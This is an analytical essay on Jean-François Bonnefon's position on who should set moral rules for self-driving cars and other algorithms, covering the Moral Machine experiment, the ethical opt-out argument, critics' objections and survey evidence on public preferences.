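# Jean-François Bonnefon on Public Input and Expert Judgment in Machine Ethics

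## Who should decide, and what Bonnefon has said

Jean-François Bonnefon is a French cognitive psychologist who studies how people judge the moral decisions that machines make. According to his online CV, he received his doctorate from the University of Toulouse in 2003, holds a senior post with the CNRS (France's national research organisation) at the Toulouse School of Economics, and chaired a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility in 2019 and 2020. Outside psychology, he is best known for the Moral Machine, a website that has asked millions of visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

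Machine ethics is the question of which moral rules should govern the decisions of automated systems. Self-driving cars raise that question most starkly in a crash dilemma, where the car cannot avoid harming someone and its behaviour determines who gets hurt. The dilemma comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. In its best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one.

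Many philosophers think no choice in the trolley dilemma is beyond reproach, and they allow a person to refuse to choose. In *Voiture autonome*, a column for the newspaper *Libération*, Bonnefon (2017) accepted that refusal in a thought experiment but argued that a society that puts self-driving cars on its roads cannot refuse in the same way. He also gave two reasons for treating cars as a special case. Human drivers act on reflex in an emergency, so nobody has ever had to reason the choice out in advance. A crash also leaves no time for anyone to reject the machine's decision, as a doctor or a judge could.

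The Moral Machine presented the dilemma as a game. *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature* in 2018 by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, with Bonnefon among the eight authors, describes how it worked. A visitor saw two pictures side by side, one in which the car stayed on course and killed one group of characters, and one in which it swerved and killed a different group. Each group had between one and five members, drawn from twenty characters that included a baby in a pushchair, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. The visitor answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture, thirteen times per session. By the time of the paper, the team had collected 39.61 million decisions. They had not asked visitors who should make the rule, or whether the majority's choices should bind anyone. The researchers have had to answer that themselves, and their answer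 does not follow from the data.

Nobody expects real cars to face many such scenarios. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, a text adapted from his book, Bonnefon agrees that they are "extremely improbable" and says the real choice arises in ordinary driving. A car that passes close to a cyclist slightly increases the danger to the cyclist and slightly reduces the danger to itself and to the car overtaking it. One such pass barely matters, but a whole fleet that drives this way will change the yearly casualty figures. This is the problem of risk distribution, or how passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others share the remaining danger. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19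 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than the total.

### Experts, majorities and informed experts

One possible answer is that experts should decide on their own. Bonnefon presents the case for this fairly in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, a 2020 chapter written with his regular collaborators Azim Shariff, a social psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab. They write that ethicists do not necessarily behave better than other people, and that their first intuitions may be no better. But training lets ethicists think more deeply and give solid justifications, whereas lay intuitions are "often untrained and uninformed".

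The opposite answer is to let the majority choose, by polling people and programming machines to follow the winning option. In much of what he has said on the subject, Bonnefon tries to correct the impression that a website with 40 million answers is a tool for doing this.

Bonnefon thinks experts and officials should make the rules after finding out what the public thinks. He says this most plainly in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, written with four co-authors, in reply to the objection that citizens are too naive to consult. Awad and colleagues "very much agree" that policy experts, and not a referendum, should settle the regulation of ethical trade-offs. They say the experts may accommodate the public's preferences or reject them, and that experts who reject them will know what friction to expect and can prepare a justification. When the experts cannot agree among themselves, they may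 use the public's preference as a tie-breaker, and in that case the public does settle the rule.

The experts here are policy experts, the people who advise on and write regulation. Bonnefon and his co-authors favor neither rule by moral philosophers nor rule by referendum.

### The record from 2016 to 2021

Bonnefon's earliest statement on who should decide appears in *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of his 2016 *Science* paper with Shariff and Rahwan: "we must start a collective discussion about the ethics" of self-driving cars. They meant a discussion of the rules that people would accept as citizens and submit to as car owners. In that sentence, they don't say who would make the final decision.

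A year later, in a *Libération* column of 19 October 2017 that he wrote alone, Bonnefon argues that authorities and carmakers should know which solutions the public finds most acceptable before they legislate and put the cars on the road. He disclaims any attempt to determine what is ethical. His example is a German expert commission that had ruled out choosing whom to save by age or sex. He does not contest the rule, and says it is not his team's role to debate its merits. But the Moral Machine answers suggest that people will be scandalised when a car sacrifices a child to avoid endangering an adult, and he wants somebody to anticipate that reaction.

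The English version of CNRS News' *The Ethics and Morals of Self-driving Cars* is dated 11.07.2017, which must mean 7 November, since the text mentions a report from that September. It ends with the sentence that best sums up Bonnefon's stance at the time, which says the goal is to anticipate public reactions and measure their potential harm, "not to incite lawmakers to concede to people's desires". In the French version, he does not want to *peser sur* (lean on) legislators to follow the popular will as the simulator measures it. The forecast of outrage is also stronger in the English, "highly probable" rather than "probable". In both versions, Bonnefon treats public opinion as a hazard that rule-makers should measure in advance, and he claims no further say for the public.

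Bonnefon wrote the 2018 *Nature* paper with seven other people, so it isn't evidence of his views alone, although the note on contributions lists him among those who planned the research, designed the experiment and wrote the text. Awad and colleagues argue that decisions about the principles "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists", partly because citizens who reject the rules may refuse the cars. They also say that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that manufacturers and policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of them. They repeat the 2017 column's point about children in more detail, saying that officials need not give children special status just because the public wants it, but that officials who decline will have to explain why and handle the backlash when a car kills a child.

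The end of the paper fits poorly with this. It describes machine ethics as a chance for people to decide "as a community" what is right and wrong, and then to build machines that follow those decisions without fail. This gives the public much more authority than a recommendation that regulators be cognizant of its views.

Bonnefon himself mixed the two ways of speaking in his talk at the Minds & Tech conference in Toulouse on 9 October 2019. "Our intention has never been to make this a global democratic exercise," he said of the Moral Machine, as VentureBeat reported. He called that "a terrible idea", although he said "governments need to know what people won't accept". But he also described the choices as "common decisions we need to make together as a community", said carmakers must not make them for everyone else, and added, "We have to design ways for people to have a voice."

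Knowing what people think is different from giving them a voice. A government can learn from a survey what people will not accept, and then ignore the result. A voice suggests a procedure in which people can press a view and expect an answer. By VentureBeat's account of the talk, Bonnefon stressed that the Moral Machine was no substitute for a real method by which communities and governments could settle what is acceptable. Such a method would have to settle who takes part, and what to do when neither the experts nor the public can agree. This partly reconciles the two aims, since the website supplies information and another institution, still to be designed, would give people a voice. VentureBeat quotes nothing from him on how much weight that voice should carry.

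Bonnefon was already using participatory language in 2016, so it would be a mistake to read this as a change of mind between 2017 and 2019. His wording seems to depend on whom he is arguing against. He talks about the community when his concern is carmakers or engineers who might settle the matter privately, and about information when he is responding to people who treat the Moral Machine as a vote.

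Bonnefon's book *La voiture qui en savait trop* came out in France on 2 October 2019, a week before the talk, and the English edition, *The Car That Knew Too Much*, followed in 2021. In the passages he adapted for *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, he gives citizens two roles. The first concerns how safe the cars must be before they go on the road in large numbers. He says that, in his opinion, it is acceptable and even imperative to use automated driving to save lives. He therefore wants safety goals for the industry, tools for regulators to assess those goals, and help for citizens to understand them and "make an educated choice" about whether to adopt the cars. The public would decide whether to use the technology, but its part in setting the goals is unclear.

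Bonnefon argues that "we" must "decide together which lives we want to save" when choosing which victims to protect first. Nobody has a theory of what a just distribution of accidents would be, he says, and today's casualty figures have no moral authority because they merely reflect drivers' reflexes and the roads they drive on. But public preferences play no part in the precedent he offers for such a decision, the European Union's ban on bull bars. These metal guards on the front of some cars protect passengers slightly and endanger pedestrians slightly. A British study in 1996 estimated that they caused two or three additional pedestrian deaths a year in the United Kingdom, and the European Union banned them after a long process of testing and legislation. In his account, experts measured a transfer of risk and legislators judged it unacceptable.

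Shariff has been blunter about majorities. In *BPR Interviews*, a conversation for the *Brown Political Review* from about the end of 2019, Sehgal quotes him as saying "I don't think ethics is a democracy". Shariff's reason is that most people lack the training of the ethicists on the German commission and could be wrong. Once researchers know what the public thinks, he says, either the trained position or the public has to move towards the other. Bonnefon and colleagues say in their chapter that they are "agnostic" between those two courses, since both require knowing what people find acceptable. Shariff goes further than Bonnefon's solo column in two ways. He says the German refusal to consider demographic characteristics is right, at least as an abstract idea, while Bonnefon had declined to assess it. He also says governments should have the last word because they answer to voters.

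### Other kinds of AI

The chapter with Shariff and Rahwan also extends the position beyond cars to algorithms that match kidney donors with patients and algorithms that advise judges on sentencing. Bonnefon and colleagues think the public can judge kidney rules almost directly, because the rules are lists of points. Before 2016, one American programme gave a patient slightly more points for being at the same centre as the donor than for being 17 years old, while another gave four times as many points for being 17. Anyone can see that the programmes differ and form a view about which is fairer.

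Sentencing is a harder case. If black and white defendants reoffend at different rates, an algorithm that scores the risk of reoffending can be equally predictive for both groups or have the same error rates for both, but it cannot do both. The authors admit that this trade-off is hard to explain in one sentence or show in a trolley-style picture, and they suspect that trade-offs like it may be the ones most in need of study. If public input is worth having only when people understand the choice, regulators will most easily get useful input on simple choices.

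Since then Bonnefon has broadened his research more than he has developed his position on who should decide. In his November 2023 slides, *Moral Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon (2023) lists the question "How do people want machines to make moral decisions?" under "alignment". Researchers usually use that word for the task of making AI systems act on human values or intentions, so his version puts the public's wishes at the centre. But this is a research question, and it does not address who should have the final word. In his sole-authored *Editorial to the special issue on morality and AI* for the journal *Cognition*, Bonnefon (2025) calls for "every effort to steer" the development of intelligent machines, and for hard questions about ethics along the way. This is compatible with everything he said about cars, but too general to add much.

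Bonnefon sounds warier of opinion surveys in an interview in Politique Internationale's *The autonomous car*. The interview is undated, but he refers to "ten years ago, in 2015", which places it around 2025. He says surveys on attitudes to self-driving cars are hard to interpret because people "lack the benchmarks to make accurate judgements" and may change their minds when they see the price. Asked about the duties of carmakers and suppliers, he replies that the answer "can only be a collective one", and names experts, lawyers and industrialists among those who must work it out, but not the public. The omission is weak evidence of his views on public input, since the question was about responsibility after a collision and he also included "all the players involved". He neither repeats nor withdraws his earlier position.

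Bonnefon's recent papers include a study of "asymmetric insights" between benefit claimants and non-claimants on the use of AI in the benefits system. It found that non-claimants misread what claimants want. A government that polls the whole country about such a system will therefore hear mostly from people who are unaffected by it and who misjudge those it affects. For welfare AI, a large sample of the general public is a poor answer to the question Bonnefon had asked in his Toulouse talk about who gets to have input.

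## Why rules the public rejects may fail, and what ethicists answer

Bonnefon's main reason for consulting the public is that people can refuse to use a machine whose moral rules they dislike. In their 2020 chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues call this refusal the ethical opt-out. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine brings its benefits only if people use it or allow it to operate.
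2. People refuse machines when they strongly reject the moral rules those machines follow.
3. Experts cannot work out from moral theory which rules people will accept.
4. Policymakers who want the benefits must therefore measure what people will accept.

Bonnefon and his co-authors imagine that ethicists agree on a rule that self-driving cars should always keep casualties to a minimum, even if that means sacrificing their own passengers. Buyers may find this so repellent that they stay with ordinary cars, and then the rule saves nobody. The argument doesn't depend on the public being right, so Bonnefon and his co-authors can concede that ethicists reason better than laypeople. It also doesn't depend on whether a government then gives way to the public or tries to persuade it, and the co-authors stay neutral on that choice.

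The claim that opting out would mean "nullifying all their expected benefits" goes too far. Some people will buy the cars anyway, so only part of the benefit would be lost. The number of deaths a fleet prevents is the number of cars multiplied by the deaths each car prevents. If a more popular rule makes each car 10 per cent less effective, it saves more lives as long as it puts at least 12 per cent more cars on the road. Crash dilemmas are so rare that the choice of rule for them would probably change each car's safety record by far less than 10 per cent. Even a small drop in sales could then lead to more deaths than the more effective rule would prevent. For anyone who counts only total deaths, this is a strong reason to choose the rule buyers want.

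Whether people will refuse cars whose rules they reject is an empirical question, and Bonnefon's team relies mostly on surveys in which people approved of self-sacrificing cars but preferred not to ride in one. Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist at Duke University who took no part in the Moral Machine study, finds such refusal plausible, though her view is an informed guess rather than further evidence. She told Inside Science that society won't trust cars that "behave in ways that conflict with their moral values".

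A policymaker who fears that people will opt out needs to know which rules they will tolerate, but the Moral Machine website recorded which of two outcomes they preferred. Someone who chooses to save a child over an adult may still happily buy a car that ignores age.

### Three uses for public preferences

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues see three uses for public preferences. Two of them, moving the rule towards the public's view and preparing to justify a rule the public dislikes, follow from the opt-out argument because they deal with likely resistance. The third is breaking a tie between experts, which the public's view can do even if nobody would boycott either rule.

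The German ethics commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine team says this looks like an attempt to fit two contradictory expert opinions into one recommendation, and suggests that regulators could let citizens' preferences decide between them. In a passage from his 2021 book, quoted in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair's *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024), Bonnefon sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists but thinks it "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences", especially where the specialists disagreed.

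Expert disagreement is clearer in kidney exchange, because it is expressed in numbers. Many patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is a poor match. An exchange programme enters these pairs in a database, and an algorithm looks for swaps and longer chains that give as many patients as possible a compatible kidney. The algorithm also awards points to each possible transplant and favours chains with more high-priority transplants. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the points in two American schemes, run by the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, using figures from before the schemes' 2016 update.

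| Patient's characteristic | Alliance | Network |
|---|---|---|
| At the same centre as the donor | 3 | 25 |
| Aged 17 or under | 2 | 100 |
| Aged 5 or under | 4 | 100 |
| Has previously been a donor | 6 | 150 |
| Has antibodies against at least 80% of the population | 10 | 125 |

Suppose a kidney could go to a 40-year-old at the donor's centre or to a 17-year-old elsewhere, and the two patients are otherwise alike. The Alliance's rule gives the 40-year-old 3 points and the 17-year-old 2, while the Network's gives the 17-year-old 100 and the 40-year-old 25. Both rules take distance and youth into account, but they weight them differently.

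Laypeople can also spot oddities within a single scheme. The Alliance gave a five-year-old twice as many points as a six-year-old, but gave a six-year-old no more points than a 17-year-old. In both schemes, a patient with antibodies against 80 per cent of the population scored far more than one at 75 per cent, but the same as one at 98 per cent.

Bonnefon and colleagues take the difference between the schemes as a sign that the trade-offs are moral and controversial. This seems right for the most part, although a programme might also have practical reasons to care about distance. The disagreement makes it harder to argue for leaving the decision to experts, because somebody would have to decide which experts. But this doesn't mean the public should choose, since the two organisations could appoint a joint panel.

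Kidney exchange is a weaker example of opting out. The chapter's examples of opting out of organ donation, declining to register as a donor and registering as a non-donor, mainly concern donation after death. In an exchange, the donor is alive and has come forward to help a particular person. A donor who withdraws in protest at the points for distance may leave that person without a transplant. Bonnefon and colleagues think the scoring rules are likely to affect participation, but they cite no evidence that any donor has withdrawn over them.

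### Who gets to refuse

A pedestrian can't opt out of self-driving cars by not buying one. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the cars' decisions can harm "third parties not involved in their adoption", giving the example of a car that puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'. A pedestrian who objects can complain, vote for a ban or stay off the street.

Defendants are in a worse position. The chapter mentions two ways to opt out of algorithms in court. American voters can elect state judges who promise not to use them, and people in Britain can turn to community-based justice such as Sharia councils. Neither is much help to someone awaiting sentence, because a defendant has at most one vote in a judicial election and Sharia councils have no power to try crimes.

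Two driving programs from *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* illustrate the difficulty. Both kill 20 people, but 19 of Program B's victims are cyclists and only one is a passenger. People who buy cars expect to be passengers, so Program B would presumably sell better, and a policymaker who worried only about lost sales would choose it.

Bonnefon and his co-authors clearly don't want this. They approve of the regulators' decision to ban bull bars "in the interest of all stakeholders", against the wishes of drivers who had chosen to fit them. But the reason for that ban was fairness to people outside the car, which is not part of the opt-out argument. Their best reply is that a machine must be permitted as well as bought, so pedestrians and cyclists count as voters who could have the cars banned. This reply works where those groups are large and organised, but it does little for defendants or any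 minority too small to swing a vote.

People's power to refuse also depends on their alternatives. Car buyers can refuse because they can keep driving ordinary cars, but a government could make that more expensive. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the ethicists Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) say that if the public is reluctant to buy a more ethical car, people "can be incentivized or even coerced". Bonnefon's team can object to coercion because the people it surveyed, who are also voters, disliked the idea of the government imposing self-sacrificing cars. Its reply to incentives is weaker, because a subsidy might overcome reluctance without any change to the rule.

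If the opt-out argument is the only reason to consider public preferences, they have practical weight but no moral authority. A policymaker would treat them as an obstacle to be managed, and would have to take a bigoted preference as seriously as a decent one if the same number of people acted on it. If experts are divided and no boycott is likely, a policymaker who lets the public break the tie needs some other reason to prefer its answer to a coin toss.

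Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons. First, if many cultures share a moral intuition, that is some evidence that the intuition is correct, provided that nobody has traced it to prejudice or bias. Second, in a liberal democracy, matching what the public wants counts in a policy's favour, although other considerations can outweigh it.

The philosopher John Harris rejects any such role for the Moral Machine's results. He calls the project "useless" and compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that moral philosophers have no grounds to claim better intuitions. They cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that expertise in philosophy makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to the order or wording of the cases. This is a fair answer to anyone who would replace the public's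 gut reactions with a philosopher's. It doesn't undermine Bonnefon's concession, because he credits ethicists with deeper thinking and better justifications, not better first reactions.

### Does the Moral Machine mislead?

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques thinks the project has done harm. Jaques's complaint in *Why the moral machine is a monster* begins with the results. Visitors tended to spare the fit and the wealthy and to sacrifice the old, the overweight and the homeless, and Jaques finds many of these preferences "actively repugnant". One reply is that nobody has to adopt them. Bonnefon explains in his 2021 book that the team included social status to show the limits of such experiments as a guide to policy, according to Hölzer's review article on the ethics of self-driving cars, *Enter Technico* (2025). A repugnant preference may also be worth knowing about if people will act on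 it.

Jaques has a better argument about where the preferences come from. Visitors who must choose between a businessperson and a homeless person, and who know nothing else about them, will base the choice on the one difference they are shown. Forcing a choice on that basis encourages people to express a bias. If so, the results are a poor guide both to what is moral and to what people will reject. Someone who picked the businessperson for lack of other information may not object to a car that ignores status. This is a serious problem for the opt-out argument, which needs the survey to predict what people will reject.

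Jaques also argues that the dilemmas pose the wrong question, since "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". To judge a rule, people should ask what would happen if every car followed it. If every car protected children at the expense of the old, Jaques says, a supermarket car park would become so dangerous for elderly people that they would lose access to public space. If every car protected pedestrians in the road by swerving onto the pavement, everyone would be safer walking in the road. Thinking this way also lets people consider other remedies, such as guardrails and better crossings.

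The car park example is exaggerated, because a rule for unavoidable crashes would rarely apply at parking speeds. But the general point is sound, and Bonnefon largely agrees with it, since he too says that the real choice is about how a whole fleet distributes risk. The point is also not a reason to stop asking the public. Jaques ends by wondering whether someone could build a game that is as appealing as the Moral Machine but asks about policies, which would be a better way to consult people.

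Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project is largely responsible for the conflict it reports between the cars people think moral and the cars people will buy. In their view, that conflict appears only if the moral car is the one that saves the most lives, and the Moral Machine shows people only cases that make this seem right. They offer counterexamples. Most people think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five strangers, and permissible to let five strangers die rather than kill your own four children. In a third case, a car that can't stop must hit either a vehicle whose passenger is wearing a seat belt or one whose passenger is not. Minimising deaths would mean hitting the vehicle with the belted passenger, which seems unfair to someone who took care. They conclude that people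 never believed in simply saving the most lives, so a car that protects its owner's family need not be immoral.

The dates are evidence against the claim that the project created the conflict. Science News reports that Bonnefon's team ran its six surveys on self-sacrificing cars between June and November 2015. The Moral Machine went online in June 2016, so it can't have shaped the answers. Furey and Hill could still say that the surveys used equally narrow cases, or that the website later spread the idea. But respondents said they would like others to buy the self-sacrificing cars. They were describing a conflict between what they wanted to buy and what they wanted everyone else to buy.

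The example of the four children doesn't remove that conflict either. A parent may have a special duty to their own children, but a carmaker or regulator has no such duty to car buyers' families, and the pedestrians have families too.

Furey and Hill have a stronger case when they deny that the project was meant only to start a conversation. In 2017, members of the Moral Machine team helped build a system that learned from the choices of 1.3 million visitors and used them to decide new dilemmas. They wrote that it could arguably make "credible decisions". Bonnefon was not a co-author, but the work helps explain why critics thought the website was meant to settle ethical questions by vote.

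### Screening preferences before using them

Savulescu and colleagues accept much of this criticism and still want to use the data. They call their method "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". It adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person justifies moral beliefs by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public and the aim is a policy. It works as follows:

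1. Researchers collect the public's preferences and screen them. They discard answers that depend on wording, order or passing mood, check that people understood the question and had time to think, and make sure the sample represents the population. Where they can, they compare what people say with what they do.
2. Policymakers gather the relevant ethical theories, principles and guidelines, giving most weight to theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism.
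3. They check each preference against the theories. The more theories support it, the stronger its claim to shape policy. If all or most reject it, they drop it, however popular it is.
4. Citizens' juries or assemblies deliberate where possible, and their conclusions go to a smaller group of policymakers and specialists. That group proposes a policy, which then enters the ordinary democratic process.

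Savulescu and colleagues test the Moral Machine's results against three ethical theories. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know whom it would affect. Kantians, on the strict reading used here, refuse to trade one person's rights for another's benefit. Savulescu and colleagues keep the preference for saving the greater number because utilitarians, contractualists and a large majority of the public support it. In a separate study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two preferred to toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues reject the preference for saving women over men because none of the three theories supports it.

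Disability is a harder case. In other research, people favoured the non-disabled even when the disability was mild. Whether a utilitarian should agree depends on how much a given disability reduces well-being, which most people, including doctors, are bad at judging. Utilitarians and probably contractualists would favour the young when the age difference is large, while Kantians would not.

The method improves on the bare opt-out argument because it gives policymakers a principled reason to ignore some preferences, but its screening is lenient in practice. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's sample of volunteers, who were disproportionately young men, partly because answers varied little between demographic groups. Although age and sex made little difference among visitors to the website, people who never visited might answer differently. They also admit they have no "ready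 recipe" for a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. The preference for saving children, which Bonnefon uses to warn of public outrage, is such a case.

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair try to fill this gap in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which adopts the method and adds human rights as a tie-breaker. One of their examples is age, on which both the theories and the surveys conflict. Moral Machine visitors strongly favoured the young, but when the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat all ages equally, 61.1 per cent did so. Paulo and Kirchmair then turn to the human right to equality, which includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

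Hölzer, a doctoral candidate in Hamburg who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, admires the book but objects that it leaves the balancing of theory and opinion "largely unspecified". Paulo and Kirchmair say that support for a policy grows as it fits more theories and more of the public's preferences, but they don't say how much popularity makes up for a missing theory, or the reverse. Hölzer adds that human rights may only repeat a moral objection to discrimination that the theories already supply, and that they can rule options out without picking a winner from the rest. These criticisms are fair. A veto is still useful, and it gives a definite answer on age, but on another question two regulators could follow the method faithfully and arrive at different rules.

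Hölzer also thinks Paulo and Kirchmair have misread one of their main figures by swapping two percentages. They report that 81.6 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent preferred equal treatment. The other results suggest that Paulo and Kirchmair are right. According to Paulo's 2024 chapter with Möck and Kirchmair, 39.7 per cent had chosen equal treatment on this question in the first study. The second study reworded that option to mention killing, and support for equal treatment on the question about age fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. A fall from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent fits that pattern, while a rise to 81.6 would be very strange.

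Hölzer's other objection is practical. Current cars can't reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and sometimes can't even tell how many people are in front of them. Swerving creates new dangers that the car can't predict, so Hölzer would have it brake by default. That would eliminate most of the choices in the Moral Machine, at least for now, but it wouldn't settle how much room a car should leave when it overtakes a cyclist.

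## What surveys and experiments show about public preferences

The main evidence for the opt-out argument comes from the six online surveys behind Bonnefon's 2016 *Science* paper. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,928 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant earned 25 cents.

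### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

The surveys mostly compared self-sacrificing cars with self-protective ones, which would never kill their own passengers to save other people.

| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
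| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each car, if you imagine a relative riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for the self-sacrificing car, 50 for the self-protective one |
| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several programs? | The self-sacrificing program got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
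| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a self-driving car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

Bonnefon and colleagues call the choice of which self-driving car to buy a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer does better with a car that protects its own passengers while other people buy cars that would sacrifice theirs. Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. But a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might backfire by putting off buyers.

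These results only loosely support the premise that people refuse machines whose moral rules they reject. Participants in Study 3 rated the self-sacrificing car's choice above the midpoint of the moral scale, even with a relative in the car, but they still preferred the other car for themselves. The danger put them off, so a better moral argument would probably not win them over. Studies 5 and 6 come closer to showing a moral objection, since people also opposed making the rule compulsory. But someone can think a sacrifice is right and still not want the state to impose it.

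The surveys are better evidence that experts can't work out from moral theory which rules people will accept. A utilitarian would have endorsed the self-sacrificing car, and most participants agreed that it was the moral choice, but they didn't want to buy it. The Moral Machine's 40 million responses are also judgments about what a car should do, so if such judgments are a poor guide to what people will buy, the larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

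It is hard to say how far sales would fall. A rating of 21 out of 100 isn't a purchase rate, and participants gave it just after imagining a crash in which their own car killed them. Few buyers will be thinking of such a crash in a showroom. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. But the argument could still hold if the surveys exaggerate the drop several times over, because even a small fall in sales could lead to more deaths than the rule would prevent.

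### Reading the Moral Machine's numbers

The Moral Machine varied nine attributes of a crash. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, with two testing each of six attributes (species, number of victims, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one that was entirely random. The program also shuffled three other attributes in every dilemma: whether the car had to swerve, whether its potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover.

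Awad and colleagues summarise the answers with a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that visitors spared the younger group minus the probability that they spared the older group, averaged over everything else that varied. The difference is 49 percentage points. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to one, and visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group about 25.5 per cent.

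The effect would be 0.49 if every visitor favoured the young about three times in four, or if 49 per cent of visitors always favoured the young and everyone else chose at random. It therefore doesn't mean that 74.5 per cent of visitors wanted to save the young. A regulator who feared a backlash would want to know which of these two cases was closer to the truth.

The 0.49 figure also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer a child to an adult, the comparison on which Bonnefon bases his forecast of outrage. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, it pools dilemmas that set children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. In a separate analysis of characters who appeared alone, visitors spared a girl only 15 percentage points more often than an adult. This isn't a direct comparison of children with adults, but it suggests that the preference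 for children over ordinary adults may be weaker than the pooled figure.

The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). The two weakest, in the figures that Paulo and colleagues give, were for pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and for staying on course over swerving (0.06). The weak preference for pedestrians matters because regulators will have to decide how to share danger between passengers and pedestrians in ordinary traffic, and the largest survey ever done on the subject found the public close to evenly split.

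Preferences also varied by country. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, grouped those with similar results, and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster contained North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster contained countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster contained Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

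The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Visitors from the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for the young and for women over men, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. No moral theory would have predicted these patterns, so they support Bonnefon's claim that someone has to measure what people accept. They also mean that a regulator in Tokyo can't rely on a worldwide average.

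The sample is an obvious weakness because it consisted of whoever chose to visit a viral website. Awad and colleagues concede that it may not match any country's population and that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They defend it by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones. This offers some reassurance about the comparisons between countries, but the same pattern would appear even if young, technically minded people were over-represented everywhere. They also say that their visitors probably resemble the first people who will use self-driving cars. That may be true of buyers, but not of the pedestrians and cyclists who will share the road.

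### Adding an equal-treatment option

The best evidence that the Moral Machine's sample didn't distort its results comes from two critics of the project. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 2,352 people who roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which of two groups a car should kill, as on the Moral Machine website, and their answers were close to those collected there.

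Bigman and Gray let the other half choose to treat both groups equally, and most of them did so on nearly every question. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was an option. Bigman and Gray concluded that the Moral Machine had made visitors appear to want inequality by giving them no way to refuse it.

In *Reply to*, their response in *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They said it would be just as accurate to describe the third option as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and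 whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but most people still chose it for age, sex, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is true, but doing so would have been hard for someone clicking through pictures, especially if Jaques is right that a forced choice makes people base their answer on whatever difference they see.

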